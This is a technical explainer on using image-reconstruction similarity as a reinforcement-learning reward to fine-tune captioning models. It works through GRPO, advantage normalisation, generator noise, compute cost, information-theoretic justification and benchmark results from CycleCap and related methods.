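# Fine-tuning multimodal models by reinforcement learning with image reconstruction as the reward

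## What it means to fine-tune on images without captions

Most image captioning models learn to describe pictures by training on ones that people have already described. Image reconstruction can improve such a model using pictures alone. The model describes a picture, a second model draws a new picture from that description without access to the original, and a program measures how closely the two pictures match. This measurement is the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to make high-scoring descriptions more likely. Researchers call this stage fine-tuning because the model can already describe images.

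*Do DALL-E and Flamingo Understand Each Other?* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2022) includes a photograph with the human caption "A gold car next to a stop sign". BLIP, a captioning model, described it as "A brown sports car parked in a parking lot". Because BLIP's caption doesn't mention the stop sign, an image generator given only that caption will probably leave it out. Comparing the generated picture with the photograph can then reveal the omission without a human caption.

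In this example, the model being trained is the captioner, BLIP. Recent captioners are vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text. The image generator produces a picture from a description; Li and colleagues used Stable Diffusion. A similarity measure compares the original with the redrawn picture, and the score is the reconstruction reward. Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues (2026), in *CycleCap*, write it as Sim(x, G(F(x))), where x is the photograph, F the captioner and G the generator. A single system can both caption and generate images. *Leveraging Unpaired Data for Vision-Language Generative Models via Cycle Consistency* presents one such system, ITIT, which has a joint encoder for images and text.

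Counting matching pixels would be a poor way to measure similarity. If the generator draws the car slightly further to the left, the pixels along its whole outline change even though the caption was right. *Learning image-to-image translation using paired and unpaired training samples* (2018) makes this objection with the analogy that a sentence translated into another language and back may keep its meaning but use different words. Many measures therefore use a neural network, such as CLIP or DINO, to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.

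A caption leaves out most of what a photograph contains, so even a good measure will never show a perfect match between the photograph and an image reconstructed from the caption. Many different cars, camera angles and skies fit the words "a gold car next to a stop sign", so Krestenitis and colleagues describe the relation between images and texts as many-to-many. The reward is useful mainly for comparing several captions of the same photograph.

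### The cost of captions and the limits of imitation

Paired data are images stored with their captions, answers or preference labels. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park et al., 2017) defines unpaired data as two sets with no information about which member of one matches which member of the other. A folder of photographs and a separate file of sentences would fit this definition.

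Paying people to caption images is expensive, and image-caption pairs collected by software are unreliable. COCO, a standard captioning dataset, has five human captions for each of the roughly 113,000 images in its usual training split. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Unsupervised Image Captioning* that such datasets still cover fewer than 100 object categories, which limits how well a captioner handles images from other sources. Scraping the web yields far more pairs, but the ITIT paper reports that the texts often correspond poorly to the images, and Krestenitis and colleagues add that they are often short. Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Cycle Consistency as Reward* that asking people or an AI model to choose the better of two captions is also expensive.

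The other difficulty is that a captioner trained on reference captions learns the annotators' brevity and phrasing along with their knowledge of the scene. *Deep Learning Approaches on Image Captioning*, a survey by Ghandi, Pourreza and Mahyar (2022), describes the standard method, in which training maximises the likelihood of the reference caption given the image. The captioner must assign a high probability to each word of the reference, given the words before it. If the reference ends at "stop sign", the captioner has to learn to end there too. The objective doesn't reward a longer caption for correctly mentioning the parking lot. Ghandi and colleagues do complain of "general and vague captions", but they blame an architecture that compresses the whole image into one vector.

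Phrasing also has a large effect on the usual scores. Feng and colleagues trained a captioner on COCO images and unrelated sentences from the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and it scored 28.6 on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human reference captions. When they replaced the Shutterstock sentences with COCO captions, still not matched to the images, the score rose to 54.9. They attributed the lower score mainly to the difference in style between the two sources. Style cannot be the whole explanation, because the COCO captions also described the training images.

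Imitation through supervised fine-tuning is still competitive. In *Re3Cap*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) say that reinforcement-learning methods for captioning still lag behind it, but that their own method overtakes it.

### Why the reward cannot flow back through the words

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the score. This requires every operation between the weights and the score to be smooth, and sampling a caption is not a smooth operation.

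A captioner produces its sentence one word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the program draws one word according to those probabilities. Suppose that after "a brown sports car" the captioner gives "parked" a probability of 0.6 and "next" a probability of 0.2. A tiny change in the weights might raise "next" to 0.201. Almost every draw would still produce the same word, so the generator would receive the same sentence and the reward would stay the same. In the rare case where the word did change, the reward would jump. Backpropagation can't get a useful gradient from either case, so Feng and colleagues, who note that word sampling "is not differentiable", used a policy gradient.

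The policy gradient avoids the obstacle by working with the average reward over all captions the model might produce. That average is the sum, over every possible caption y, of P(y | x) · R(y), where P is the captioner's probability for the caption and R is the reward. With the generator and the similarity measure held fixed, only P depends on the captioner's weights, and P changes smoothly. Since the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P, the gradient of the average reward takes this form:

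∇E[R] = E[ R(y) · ∇ log P(y | x) ]

The right-hand side is an average, so a program can estimate it from samples. It draws some captions, has the generator reconstruct the image from each one, and changes the weights to raise each caption's log-probability in proportion to its reward. It doesn't need derivatives of the generator or the similarity measure. *Zero-Shot Dual Machine Translation* (2018), which applies the same estimate to translation, also subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward. Suppose the caption without the stop sign earned 0.5 and one with the sign earned 0.7. Subtracting the mean of 0.6 would leave −0.1 and +0.1, so the update would make the first caption less likely and the second more likely. GRPO, the policy-gradient method in CycleCap, compares the rewards of captions of the same image.

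The drawback of this approach is noise. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, report that random sampling produced very large variance and sometimes unreasonable translations. They replaced it with beam search, which keeps the most probable sentences, and accepted an approximate gradient.

Li and colleagues tried bypassing the sampling step. Their generator receives a blend of word embeddings, weighted by the captioner's full table of word probabilities, instead of words. This makes every operation smooth, so backpropagation works. To avoid the computation needed to generate a complete picture, they add noise to the original photograph and measure how well Stable Diffusion, guided by the blended caption, predicts that noise. This also removes the need for a separate similarity measure.

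The method raised BLIP's CIDEr score from 109.7 to 111.8 on NoCaps, a benchmark with many objects that COCO lacks, when human captions were still in the training objective. With the reconstruction term alone, the score fell to 102.3, and Li and colleagues concluded that human supervision keeps the model from overfitting the reconstruction objective. The drop suggests that discarding captions altogether is risky, though this method trains on blended words, whereas a policy gradient trains on actual sentences.

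### From round-trip translation to redrawn photographs

Zhu and colleagues call a mapping cycle consistent if going from one domain to the other and back returns the starting point. Translators used this idea long before neural networks existed, checking their work by translating it back. Zhu and colleagues mention this in their history of the idea, along with Mark Twain's humorous use of back-translation and the decades-old practice in visual tracking of following an object forwards and then backwards through a video.

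In 2016, Xia and colleagues used round-trip translation to compute a reward. One model translates an English sentence into French, and the reconstruction reward is the log probability that a second model assigns to the original English sentence given that French. A French language model provides another reward for how natural the intermediate sentence is. The reconstruction reward has a weight of 0.995, and the naturalness reward has a weight of 0.005. Both translators then learn from text in a single language.

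However, the researchers first trained both models on sentence pairs. They also mixed pairs into the early stages of dual learning and gradually withdrew them. With 10% of a collection of 12 million pairs, the French-to-English model scored 27.50 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. A model trained without dual learning scored 22.27 with the same 10% and 27.49 with the full collection. Within two years, the Chinese-to-English system in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) also used dual learning on single-language text.

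CycleGAN applied the principle to two collections of pictures, such as horses and zebras. One network turns horses into zebras, another turns zebras into horses, and two discriminator networks are trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. A translation network could fool its discriminator by matching each horse with an arbitrary zebra, so Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for the pixel difference between each original and the version that has been translated and then translated back. Generated pictures, unlike sampled words, allow backpropagation through both translation networks, so CycleGAN needed no policy gradient.

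A round trip can succeed even when the intermediate step is wrong. If one translator swaps "left" and "right" and the other swaps them back, the sentence comes back unchanged. The theoretical analysis in *Dual Learning* (2020) includes an undesired case that the method does not detect, and CycleGAN turned out to encode hidden information in its intermediate pictures.

Feng and colleagues applied reconstruction to captioning without any image-caption pairs. Their policy gradient combined a reward for sentences that a discriminator classified as human-written, a reward for naming objects that a detector had found in the image, and a reconstruction reward. Image generators of the time could not draw complex scenes at high resolution, so the system rebuilt an embedding of the image from the caption instead of the image itself. Adding the reconstruction reward to the other two helped little, raising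 CIDEr from 24.1 to 25.5 with Shutterstock sentences and from 48.8 to 49.0 with COCO sentences. Also training the system to rebuild sentences produced a larger gain. These results are weak evidence of what a modern generator could contribute.

Once generators could draw whole scenes, Li and colleagues used them to rank captions without any training. They sampled ten captions per image from BLIP, used Stable Diffusion to generate an image from each, and kept the caption whose image was closest to the original. On NoCaps, the chosen captions had a CIDEr score of 80.3, compared with an average of 74.1 for the sampled captions. That baseline is low, since the same paper lists 109.7 for BLIP on NoCaps in its fine-tuning experiments. Still, closer reconstructions were associated with better captions under every similarity measure and caption score they tried. Bahng and colleagues later used such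 rankings to train a reward model, and Krestenitis and colleagues used the similarity score itself as the reward.

### The supervision that remains

Fine-tuning on images without captions still relies on a great deal of human labelling, the largest share of it in the image generator's training data. Stable Diffusion and similar models learned from vast numbers of image-text pairs collected from the web. Li and colleagues give the LAION dataset as an example. The generator can draw a stop sign on request only because many of its training images came with text that named one. When the words "stop sign" raise the reward for the redrawn car picture, the captioner is learning indirectly from those captions.

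Similarity measures differ in the supervision behind them. CLIP learned from images paired with text. LPIPS and DreamSim rely on human judgements of similarity. Researchers collect these judgements as comparisons because, according to *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), people find it hard to score pairs of images consistently. In the usual test, as *LipSim* (2023) describes it, a person sees a reference image and two variations, and picks the variation more similar to the reference. NIGHTS, the dataset behind DreamSim, contains 20,019 such triplets by the count in *DiffSim* (2024). According to *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), DreamSim combines embeddings from several models and adjusts them to fit these judgements, and text-to-image models made the images that people judged. Some image-text supervision therefore also enters DreamSim through those images.

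Unlike the other similarity measures, DINO learned from images alone. Li and colleagues found that it ranked captions about as well as CLIP did. A developer can thus use a similarity measure trained without text or human judgements with little apparent loss, at least in ranking. The generator, however, still learned from image-text pairs.

The captioner also starts with prior training. BLIP had trained on 129 million images with text, and the versions that Li and colleagues fine-tuned had already trained on COCO's human captions. This prior training may limit how much fine-tuning can improve the captions. Jia and colleagues, citing earlier work on reinforcement learning, argue that the method mostly selects among captions the base model could already produce. If none of the sampled captions mentions the stop sign, the reward can't reinforce mentioning it. Even Feng and colleagues, who used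 no image-caption pairs, relied on an object detector trained on the labelled OpenImages dataset, and they chose their Shutterstock sentences by searching for COCO's 80 category names.

"Unsupervised", or "self-supervised" in the wording of Krestenitis and colleagues, therefore describes only the fine-tuning data: the images used at this stage need no captions, answers or preference labels. The term applied more fully to CycleGAN, whose networks were trained from scratch on nothing but two unmatched sets of pictures. Fine-tuning without captions is still useful, because uncaptioned photographs are plentiful and a developer can add more without paying annotators. However, Li and colleagues warn that complex images may remain difficult where the models' pretraining data covered them poorly. For example, a correct description of a specialised medical scan would earn little reward if the generator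 had never learned what the terms in it look like, and someone would first have to train the generator on captioned scans.

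## One training step, from image to caption to redrawn image

A training step starts with a batch of photographs. For each photograph x, the captioner samples n captions, y₁ to yₙ, and each caption earns its own reconstruction reward:

Rᵢ = Sim(x, G(yᵢ))

A program compares the n rewards and adjusts the captioner's weights accordingly. The generator G and the similarity measure don't change. The adjusted captioner then describes the next batch. Krestenitis and colleagues sample eight captions per photograph.

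The method for comparing the rewards, GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of the outputs sampled for the same input. This suits captioning, because some photographs are much easier to redraw than others. A careless caption of a plain white mug might score 0.9, while an excellent caption of a crowded market might score 0.4. GRPO compares each caption only with others of the same photograph, so the careless caption gains no advantage from the mug being easy to redraw.

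### The GRPO objective

The program first turns each reward into an advantage, which is the reward's distance from the group's mean in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₙ)) / sd(R₁, …, Rₙ)

It then changes the captioner's weights, θ, to increase this objective:

J(θ) = E[ (1/n) Σᵢ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

ρᵢ = π_θ(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x)

E is an average over photographs and sampled captions. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the captioner assigns to caption y for photograph x with its current weights. π_old is the captioner when it generated this group of captions, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before fine-tuning. The ratio ρᵢ measures how much more or less likely caption yᵢ has become since it was generated. A ratio of 1.1 means the caption is now 10% more likely than it was then.

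If the program makes only one update per group, as in *DeepSeekMath*, every ratio equals 1 when it computes the gradient. Apart from the KL term, the gradient is then the average of Aᵢ · ∇ log π_θ(yᵢ | x), which is the ordinary policy gradient with the advantage in place of the reward. A developer may prefer several updates per group, because the rewards take a lot of computation and the program can reuse them. But each update moves the captioner further from the version that wrote the captions.

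Clipping limits this movement by replacing any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a caption has an advantage of +1.39. Once the caption's probability has risen by more than 20%, raising it further doesn't increase the objective, so the caption stops influencing the update. If other updates have instead lowered the caption's ratio to 0.7, the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped value, so the gradient can still push the probability back up.

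Krestenitis and colleagues write one ratio for the whole caption, whereas *DeepSeekMath* uses one for each token (a word or part of a word). The difference is large for long captions. If each of 200 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the ratio for the whole caption rises to 1.001²⁰⁰, or about 1.22, which exceeds a limit of 1.2 even though each token's own ratio is only 1.001.

The last term is the KL penalty, weighted by β. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero only when they are identical. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each token as r − log r − 1, where r is the frozen model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. If fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, then r is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. The penalty discourages the captioner from abandoning its original way of writing just to suit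 the generator. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the penalty from the objective rather than from the rewards, so it doesn't affect the advantages.

Every token in a caption receives the same advantage. If a caption correctly mentions the stop sign but gets the car's colour wrong, and still scores above its group's mean, the update reinforces the wrong colour along with the sign. Training can correct this only over many groups, in which captions with the right colour tend to score higher. In the token-level version, a token's weight also depends on the length of its caption. *DAPO* (2025) points out that GRPO averages over the tokens within each output before averaging over outputs, so a token in a 200-token caption has a fifth of the weight of a token in a 40-token caption.

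### What normalisation does to small differences

Suppose the captioner writes four captions of the gold car next to the stop sign, and the pictures redrawn from them have similarities of 0.50, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.70 to the photograph. The mean is 0.60, so the differences from the mean are −0.10, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.10. The average of the squared differences is 0.0052, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.072. Dividing each difference by 0.072 gives the advantages in the first row of the table.

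| Captions | Similarities | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | 0.50, 0.58, 0.62, 0.70 | 0.0721 | −1.39, −0.28, +0.28, +1.39 |
| Nearly equivalent | 0.599, 0.600, 0.600, 0.601 | 0.0007 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |

This is the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of captions, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by one less than that number would give about ±1.20 and ±0.24 for the first group.

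In the second row, the four captions are almost equally good. The best and the worst differ by 0.002, a hundredth of the gap in the first group, yet their advantages are slightly larger. Normalisation has turned a negligible difference into a full-size update. Some implementations, including the one in *expo* (2026), add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this helps little unless the constant is comparable to the standard deviation. Adding 0.0001 would reduce an advantage of 1.41 to 1.24.

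Only exact ties in score avoid the problem in the second row. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes how a group contributes almost nothing to the gradient when most of its outputs earn the same score. Exact ties are common when a program marks answers as right or wrong, but a similarity score with many decimal places almost never produces them, so a reconstruction reward is much more exposed to the problem.

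In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this problem "illusory advantage". They show that the gradient contains a factor of 1/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation, and they blame this factor for failures in training image generators, where scores kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark or oversaturated. The same formula amplifies small differences between captions, but their experiments did not involve captioners, so it is an inference that the damage there would be comparable. Amplifying a difference of 0.001 helps an already good captioner keep learning if the difference reflects a real improvement, but it reinforces noise if the difference comes from random variation in the redrawn image.

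Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Klear-Reasoner* argues that the division removes bias between prompts by putting hard and easy inputs on the same scale. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) concludes that dividing gives a biased estimate of the true advantage, and recommends dropping the division and discarding prompts whose outputs get nearly equal scores. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also subtracts the mean without dividing. Without the division, the largest advantages in the example would be 0.10 in the first group and 0.001 in the second, so the second group's nearly equivalent captions would hardly affect the captioner.

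Wang and colleagues object that smaller advantages only slow the exploitation of a flawed score. They have a separately trained model compare the outputs in pairs, and use each output's share of wins as its reward. Comparing the similarity scores themselves in this way would not help, because any four different scores would give win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and so the same advantages, however close the scores were. For a reconstruction reward, subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation is a simpler way to give small differences little weight.

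### Random variation in the redrawn picture

Current image generators usually start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step, so a caption that doesn't say which way the car faces may produce a car facing left one time and right the next. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions*, note that the generator can shift or mirror a whole layout at random. The reward thus depends on the starting noise as well as the caption. If the similarity score for one caption typically varies by 0.02 between drawings, chance could easily determine the order of the captions that scored 0.58 and 0.62, and it would entirely determine the order within the nearly equivalent group.

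Krestenitis and colleagues reduce this variation by fixing the random seed for each photograph, so the generator draws all captions of that photograph from the same starting noise. If that noise tends to place the car on the left, it will probably do so for most of the captions, and subtracting the group's mean largely removes the effect.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Remote Sensing Image Captions Beyond Metric Biases*, also hold the noise constant in ReconScore, a reconstruction score for captions of satellite images. They argue that any variation in the picture must then come from the meaning of the text. But even with a fixed seed, a synonym or a different word order changes the generator's input and may move the car. In one of their tests, a language model wrote short, medium and long captions from the same facts, and the average scores were 75.7, 75.8 and 75.0, so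 wording mattered little on average. GRPO, however, compares captions of the same photograph, and the averages don't show how much individual scores moved.

A fixed seed also makes the reward depend on a single drawing, which may suit one caption by chance. A developer can reduce this effect by redrawing each caption from several seeds, using the same seeds for every caption in the group, and averaging the similarities. With K independent drawings, the random part of the score shrinks by a factor of √K, so four drawings would reduce a typical variation of 0.02 to 0.01 but quadruple the number of pictures. The developer could instead use the same computation for more captions or photographs. Krestenitis and colleagues draw only one picture per caption.

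### Where the computation goes

For every caption, the captioner writes the text token by token, the generator draws a picture from it, and the similarity measure compares that picture with the original. The program then computes the caption's probability under the trained and frozen models and backpropagates through the trained one. The comparison takes little compute, usually one pass of each picture through a network. Drawing takes much more because a diffusion generator runs a large network many times for each picture.

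Chen and colleagues timed five generators on a consumer graphics card, with 28 steps per picture and a maximum side length of 1,024 pixels. Text2Earth was the fastest at about 3 seconds per picture, while Z-Image took 28 and FLUX.2 [dev] took 95. With eight captions per photograph, Z-Image would take almost four minutes to redraw one photograph from all of them.

Krestenitis and colleagues report 270 GPU-hours for training a captioner with 1 billion parameters and 430 for one with 7 billion. They used about 83,000 photographs once each, so the generator had to draw about 664,000 pictures. That works out to between 1.5 and 2.3 seconds of GPU time per caption for the whole process. At 28 seconds per picture, the drawing alone would have taken more than 5,000 GPU-hours. The comparison is rough because the hardware differed, but it indicates that the generator's speed largely determines whether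 the method is practical.

The two totals suggest that the captioner accounts for less than half of the training time. The larger captioner was seven times the size of the smaller one and wrote captions about twice as long, but training took only about 60% longer. Drawing the pictures probably takes most of the remaining time. Krestenitis and colleagues found that total computation grows roughly in proportion to n, as expected, since nearly every operation is repeated for each caption.

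### Why the reward should favour informative captions

The theoretical case for the reward rests on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the caption reduces uncertainty about the photograph. If X is the photograph, Y is the caption and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, then:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

If a collection has eight equally likely photographs, identifying one takes three yes-or-no answers, so H(X) is 3 bits. A caption that fits four of the photographs equally well leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit of information. A caption that fits only one photograph carries all 3 bits.

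For real photographs nobody can compute H(X | Y), because it requires the true probability p(x | y) of every possible photograph given the caption. A bound by Barber and Agakov replaces this with the probability q(x | y) from any decoder that reconstructs x from y:

I(X; Y) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(x | y)]

*Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* (2016) derives the bound from the fact that KL divergence is never negative. No decoder q can give the photographs that belong to a caption a higher average log-probability than the true distribution p does, so replacing p with q can never raise the right-hand side. The bound is exact when q equals p.

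H(X) depends only on the photographs, so the captioner can raise the bound only by raising E[log q(x | y)], the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) uses the same reasoning to justify a reconstruction objective for coordinating several learning agents. In captioning, log q(x | y) could serve directly as the reward, and Xia and colleagues used a reward of this form for round-trip translation. Captions score badly if they are vague, because the decoder has to spread its probability over many photographs, or if they are false, because it assigns more probability to the wrong ones.

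The bound can rise without the caption carrying more information. According to *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023), the gap between the bound and the true value is the average KL divergence between p and q. Suppose a caption fits two of the eight photographs, and so carries 2 bits, but uses a technical term that the decoder can't interpret. If the decoder then gives all eight photographs a probability of 1/8, the bound is 3 − 3 = 0 bits. Replacing the term with a familiar word could raise the bound to 2 bits without adding any information. The captioner can therefore increase its reward either by adding information about the image or by adapting its wording to the generator.

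CycleCap and ReconScore also use the similarity of a single redrawn picture instead of log q(x | y). Chen and colleagues try to connect the two quantities by assuming that the images' embeddings follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the surface of a sphere. If the distribution is centred on the embedding of the redrawn picture x̂, then:

log q(x | y) = κ · cos(x, x̂) + constant

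Here κ describes how tightly the distribution clusters around its centre. Raising the cosine then raises the log-probability, as the bound requires.

The equation holds across captions only if κ is the same for all of them, which is implausible. "A car" allows far more varied pictures than "a gold car next to a stop sign", so its distribution should be wider. The centre is also uncertain, because x̂ is a single drawing and another seed would have produced a different one. Chen and colleagues avoid this by assuming an ideal generator that turns each text into one fixed picture. But such a generator would give every other picture a probability of zero, so the spread in the formula is assumed rather than derived from the generator.

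Average similarity and log-probability can also rank captions differently. For example, the generator might draw a near-perfect copy from one caption half the time and an unrelated scene the other half, but always draw a moderately similar picture from another caption. The two captions could have the same average similarity, even though only the first makes the original photograph a likely result. The information bound therefore applies to a perceptual similarity score only by analogy.

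*Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) also warns that the entropy identity alone doesn't make an image generator's training loss a bound on likelihood. It did find that generators reached a lower loss when their training captions carried more information about the images, as estimated by a frozen vision-language model. The theory gives good reason to expect that images are easier to redraw from informative captions, but the strength of that relation has to be measured.

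Chen and colleagues altered human captions of satellite images in two ways, either rewording them without changing the meaning or keeping most of the words and inserting a factual error. ReconScore averaged 80.2 for the reworded captions and 77.5 for the false ones. CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the image directly, was slightly higher for the false captions, at 74.9 compared with 74.0. ReconScore's rank correlation with experts' rankings of captions was 28.75, where 100 is perfect agreement, and CLIPScore's was 25.75. ReconScore thus favours accurate captions on average, but its rankings often differ from the experts'. These tests used finished captions, and training a captioner on ReconScore would push it towards captions that the score wrongly rates highly.

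### What the reward cannot see

A correct detail in a caption adds nothing to the reward if the generator can't draw it. For example, a captioner can transcribe a shop sign perfectly and gain no reward if the generator garbles the letters. Tang and colleagues redrew images from the captions of 13 captioners and had another model answer questions about the redrawn images. On general questions, the best captioner's images scored 4.7 points below the originals. The gap was 13.3 points for locating objects and 20.0 for reading text. Part of these gaps came from captions that omitted the text or the positions, and the rest came from the generator and the answering model.

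A true detail can even lower the reward. Wang and colleagues found that image generators did poorly on the grammar category of their benchmark, which includes negation. If the caption correctly says that there is no driver in the gold car, the generator may draw one, and the picture will match the photograph less well than if the caption hadn't mentioned a driver. Some generators also process only the beginning of a caption. Text2Earth stops after 77 tokens, so anything later has no effect on the picture. Mentioning a detail that the generator would have added anyway, such as a road under the car, doesn't raise the reward.

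The reward doesn't penalise false details that leave the redrawn image unchanged. *CCCaption* (2026) defines a caption's completeness as the number of facts it shares with the image, divided by the number of facts in the image. Correctness is the same number of shared facts divided by the number of facts in the caption. Suppose a photograph of a car contains ten facts, and a caption states five, four of which are true. Its completeness is 4/10 and its correctness is 4/5. If the caption also claims that the car has a new engine, and the photograph shows no sign of one, correctness falls to 4/6. But the generator can't show an engine under a closed bonnet, so the redrawn image and the reward may stay the same.

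GRPO can then reinforce the sentence about the invented engine. If the caption scores above its group's mean because it mentions the stop sign, the engine sentence receives the same positive advantage as the rest. Only the KL penalty opposes the change, and it depends on how much more likely the sentence has become, regardless of whether the sentence is true.

*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats completeness and correctness as separate parts of the reward. Nobody has the full list of facts in an image, so the method uses a reference caption as a partial list and has a model check disagreements against the image. This can penalise a visible error that would not show up in a redrawn image, but it requires a reference caption for every training image. A reconstruction reward needs no reference captions, but it combines completeness and correctness in one similarity score. A caption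 can therefore gain more from one true detail that can be drawn than it loses from several false ones that barely change the picture.

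## Training a captioner against a fixed image generator

CycleCap applies the reconstruction reward in its simplest form, training only the captioner. Krestenitis and colleagues used it to fine-tune four vision-language models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters: InternVL3-1B, Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The training images were the roughly 83,000 photographs of everyday scenes in COCO's 2014 training split, without their captions. Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) generated an image from each of eight captions per photograph, and DreamSim supplied the reward. A second run of the 7B model used FLUX.1-dev as the generator. Training took 270 to 430 GPU-hours per captioner on two A100 graphics cards.

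Krestenitis and colleagues froze each captioner's image encoder, the network that turns the photograph into numbers for the language model. They trained the rest of the captioner with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The captioner could therefore learn to make better use of what the encoder already extracted from the pixels, but not to extract anything new.

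The training prompt also instructed the captioner to write a caption from which a text-to-image model could recreate the image, and listed details to include, such as object colours, spatial layout, lighting, camera angle, artistic style and visible text. The reward was then higher for captions that produced images closer to the original.

### How much the captions improved

Krestenitis and colleagues tested the captioners on four benchmarks:

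- CompreCap has 560 annotated images. It scores a caption on how many of the objects it covers and how accurately it describes their attributes and relations.
- CAPability covers nine aspects of an image, including the number of objects, the camera angle and the style, with about 1,000 images for each.
- CapsBench has 200 images. A language model answers yes-or-no questions about each image using only the caption.
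- MMHal has 96 images with difficult questions. A language model scores the captioner's answers from 0, for a fully hallucinated answer, to 6. A hallucination is a statement about something that the image doesn't show.

None of these benchmarks involves redrawing an image or using DreamSim, so a captioner can't do well on them just by adapting its wording to SD3. The table gives the scores before and after fine-tuning with SD3.

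| Captioner | CompreCap | CAPability | CapsBench | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 60.24 → 62.49 | 69.37 → 70.89 | 71.93 → 73.37 | 3.29 → 3.36 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 59.35 → 62.09 | 69.20 → 70.96 | 69.70 → 72.11 | 3.63 → 3.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 59.21 → 62.42 | 68.70 → 71.45 | 69.52 → 73.56 | 3.78 → 4.09 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 61.73 → 63.06 | 70.47 → 72.95 | 74.17 → 76.38 | 3.85 → 4.02 |

All sixteen scores rose, but the gains were modest, ranging from 1.3 to 4.0 points on the three benchmarks scored out of 100. The fine-tuned 2B model scored higher than the original 7B model on CompreCap and CAPability, but lower on CapsBench and MMHal. Before fine-tuning, the 2B model had trailed the 7B model by only 2.4 points on CompreCap and 1.3 on CAPability.

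Krestenitis and colleagues give no margins of error, but their test of different group sizes gives a rough idea of the noise. With two, four and eight captions per photograph, the 7B model scored 72.40, 72.17 and 72.95 on CAPability. There is no obvious reason why four captions should work worse than two, so differences of a few tenths of a point probably mean little. Most of the gains in the table are much larger.

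Nearly two-thirds of the 7B model's gain on CAPability came from three of the nine aspects. Its score rose from 74.37 to 80.20 for style, from 60.67 to 65.12 for the number of objects, and from 54.83 to 58.73 for identifying characters. The improvement in style is surprising because nearly all COCO images are ordinary photographs, which offer little practice in telling a watercolour from a cartoon. The captioner could probably already recognise styles and learned to mention them more often because the training prompt asked for them, which is consistent with the image encoder being frozen during training.

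The captioners' scores on five benchmarks of general visual understanding and reasoning changed little, even though training on captions alone could have damaged their other abilities. On MMBench, for example, the 7B model's score rose from 78.30 to 78.81.

### Ranking captions before training

Two earlier methods also redraw images from captions, but finish all the redrawing before they train the captioner. For the first, which Krestenitis and colleagues call CyclePref, Bahng and colleagues had 11 captioners, with between 0.5 and 40 billion parameters, describe about 7,600 images. SD3 redrew the image from each caption, and DreamSim measured how similar the result was to the original. In each pair of captions for the same image, the preferred caption was the one that produced the more similar redrawing. Eleven captions give 55 possible pairs per image, and 398,000 pairs remained after filtering.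 Bahng and colleagues included older captioners that write short or hallucinated captions so that the dataset would contain clear examples of bad captions.

A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains a captioner on the pairs. It needs no reward during training, because it minimises this loss for each pair:

L = −log σ( β [ log (π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] )

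Here y⁺ is the preferred caption, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. As in GRPO, π_θ is the captioner in training and π_ref is its frozen copy. At the start the two are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred caption and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, or about 1.39. With β set to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.626. DPO thus raises the probability of the preferred caption relative to the rejected one, and β controls how strongly the captioner's departure from its frozen copy affects the loss.

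The second method, *RICO* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), has FLUX.1-dev redraw an image from its caption, then shows the original, the redrawn picture and the caption to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. GPT-4o looks for differences between the two pictures and rewrites the caption to correct errors and add missing details. After two rounds, further rewriting brings only marginal gains. The comparison produces written feedback instead of a similarity score, so it can identify a specific omission, such as a missing stop sign, that would only lower a score.

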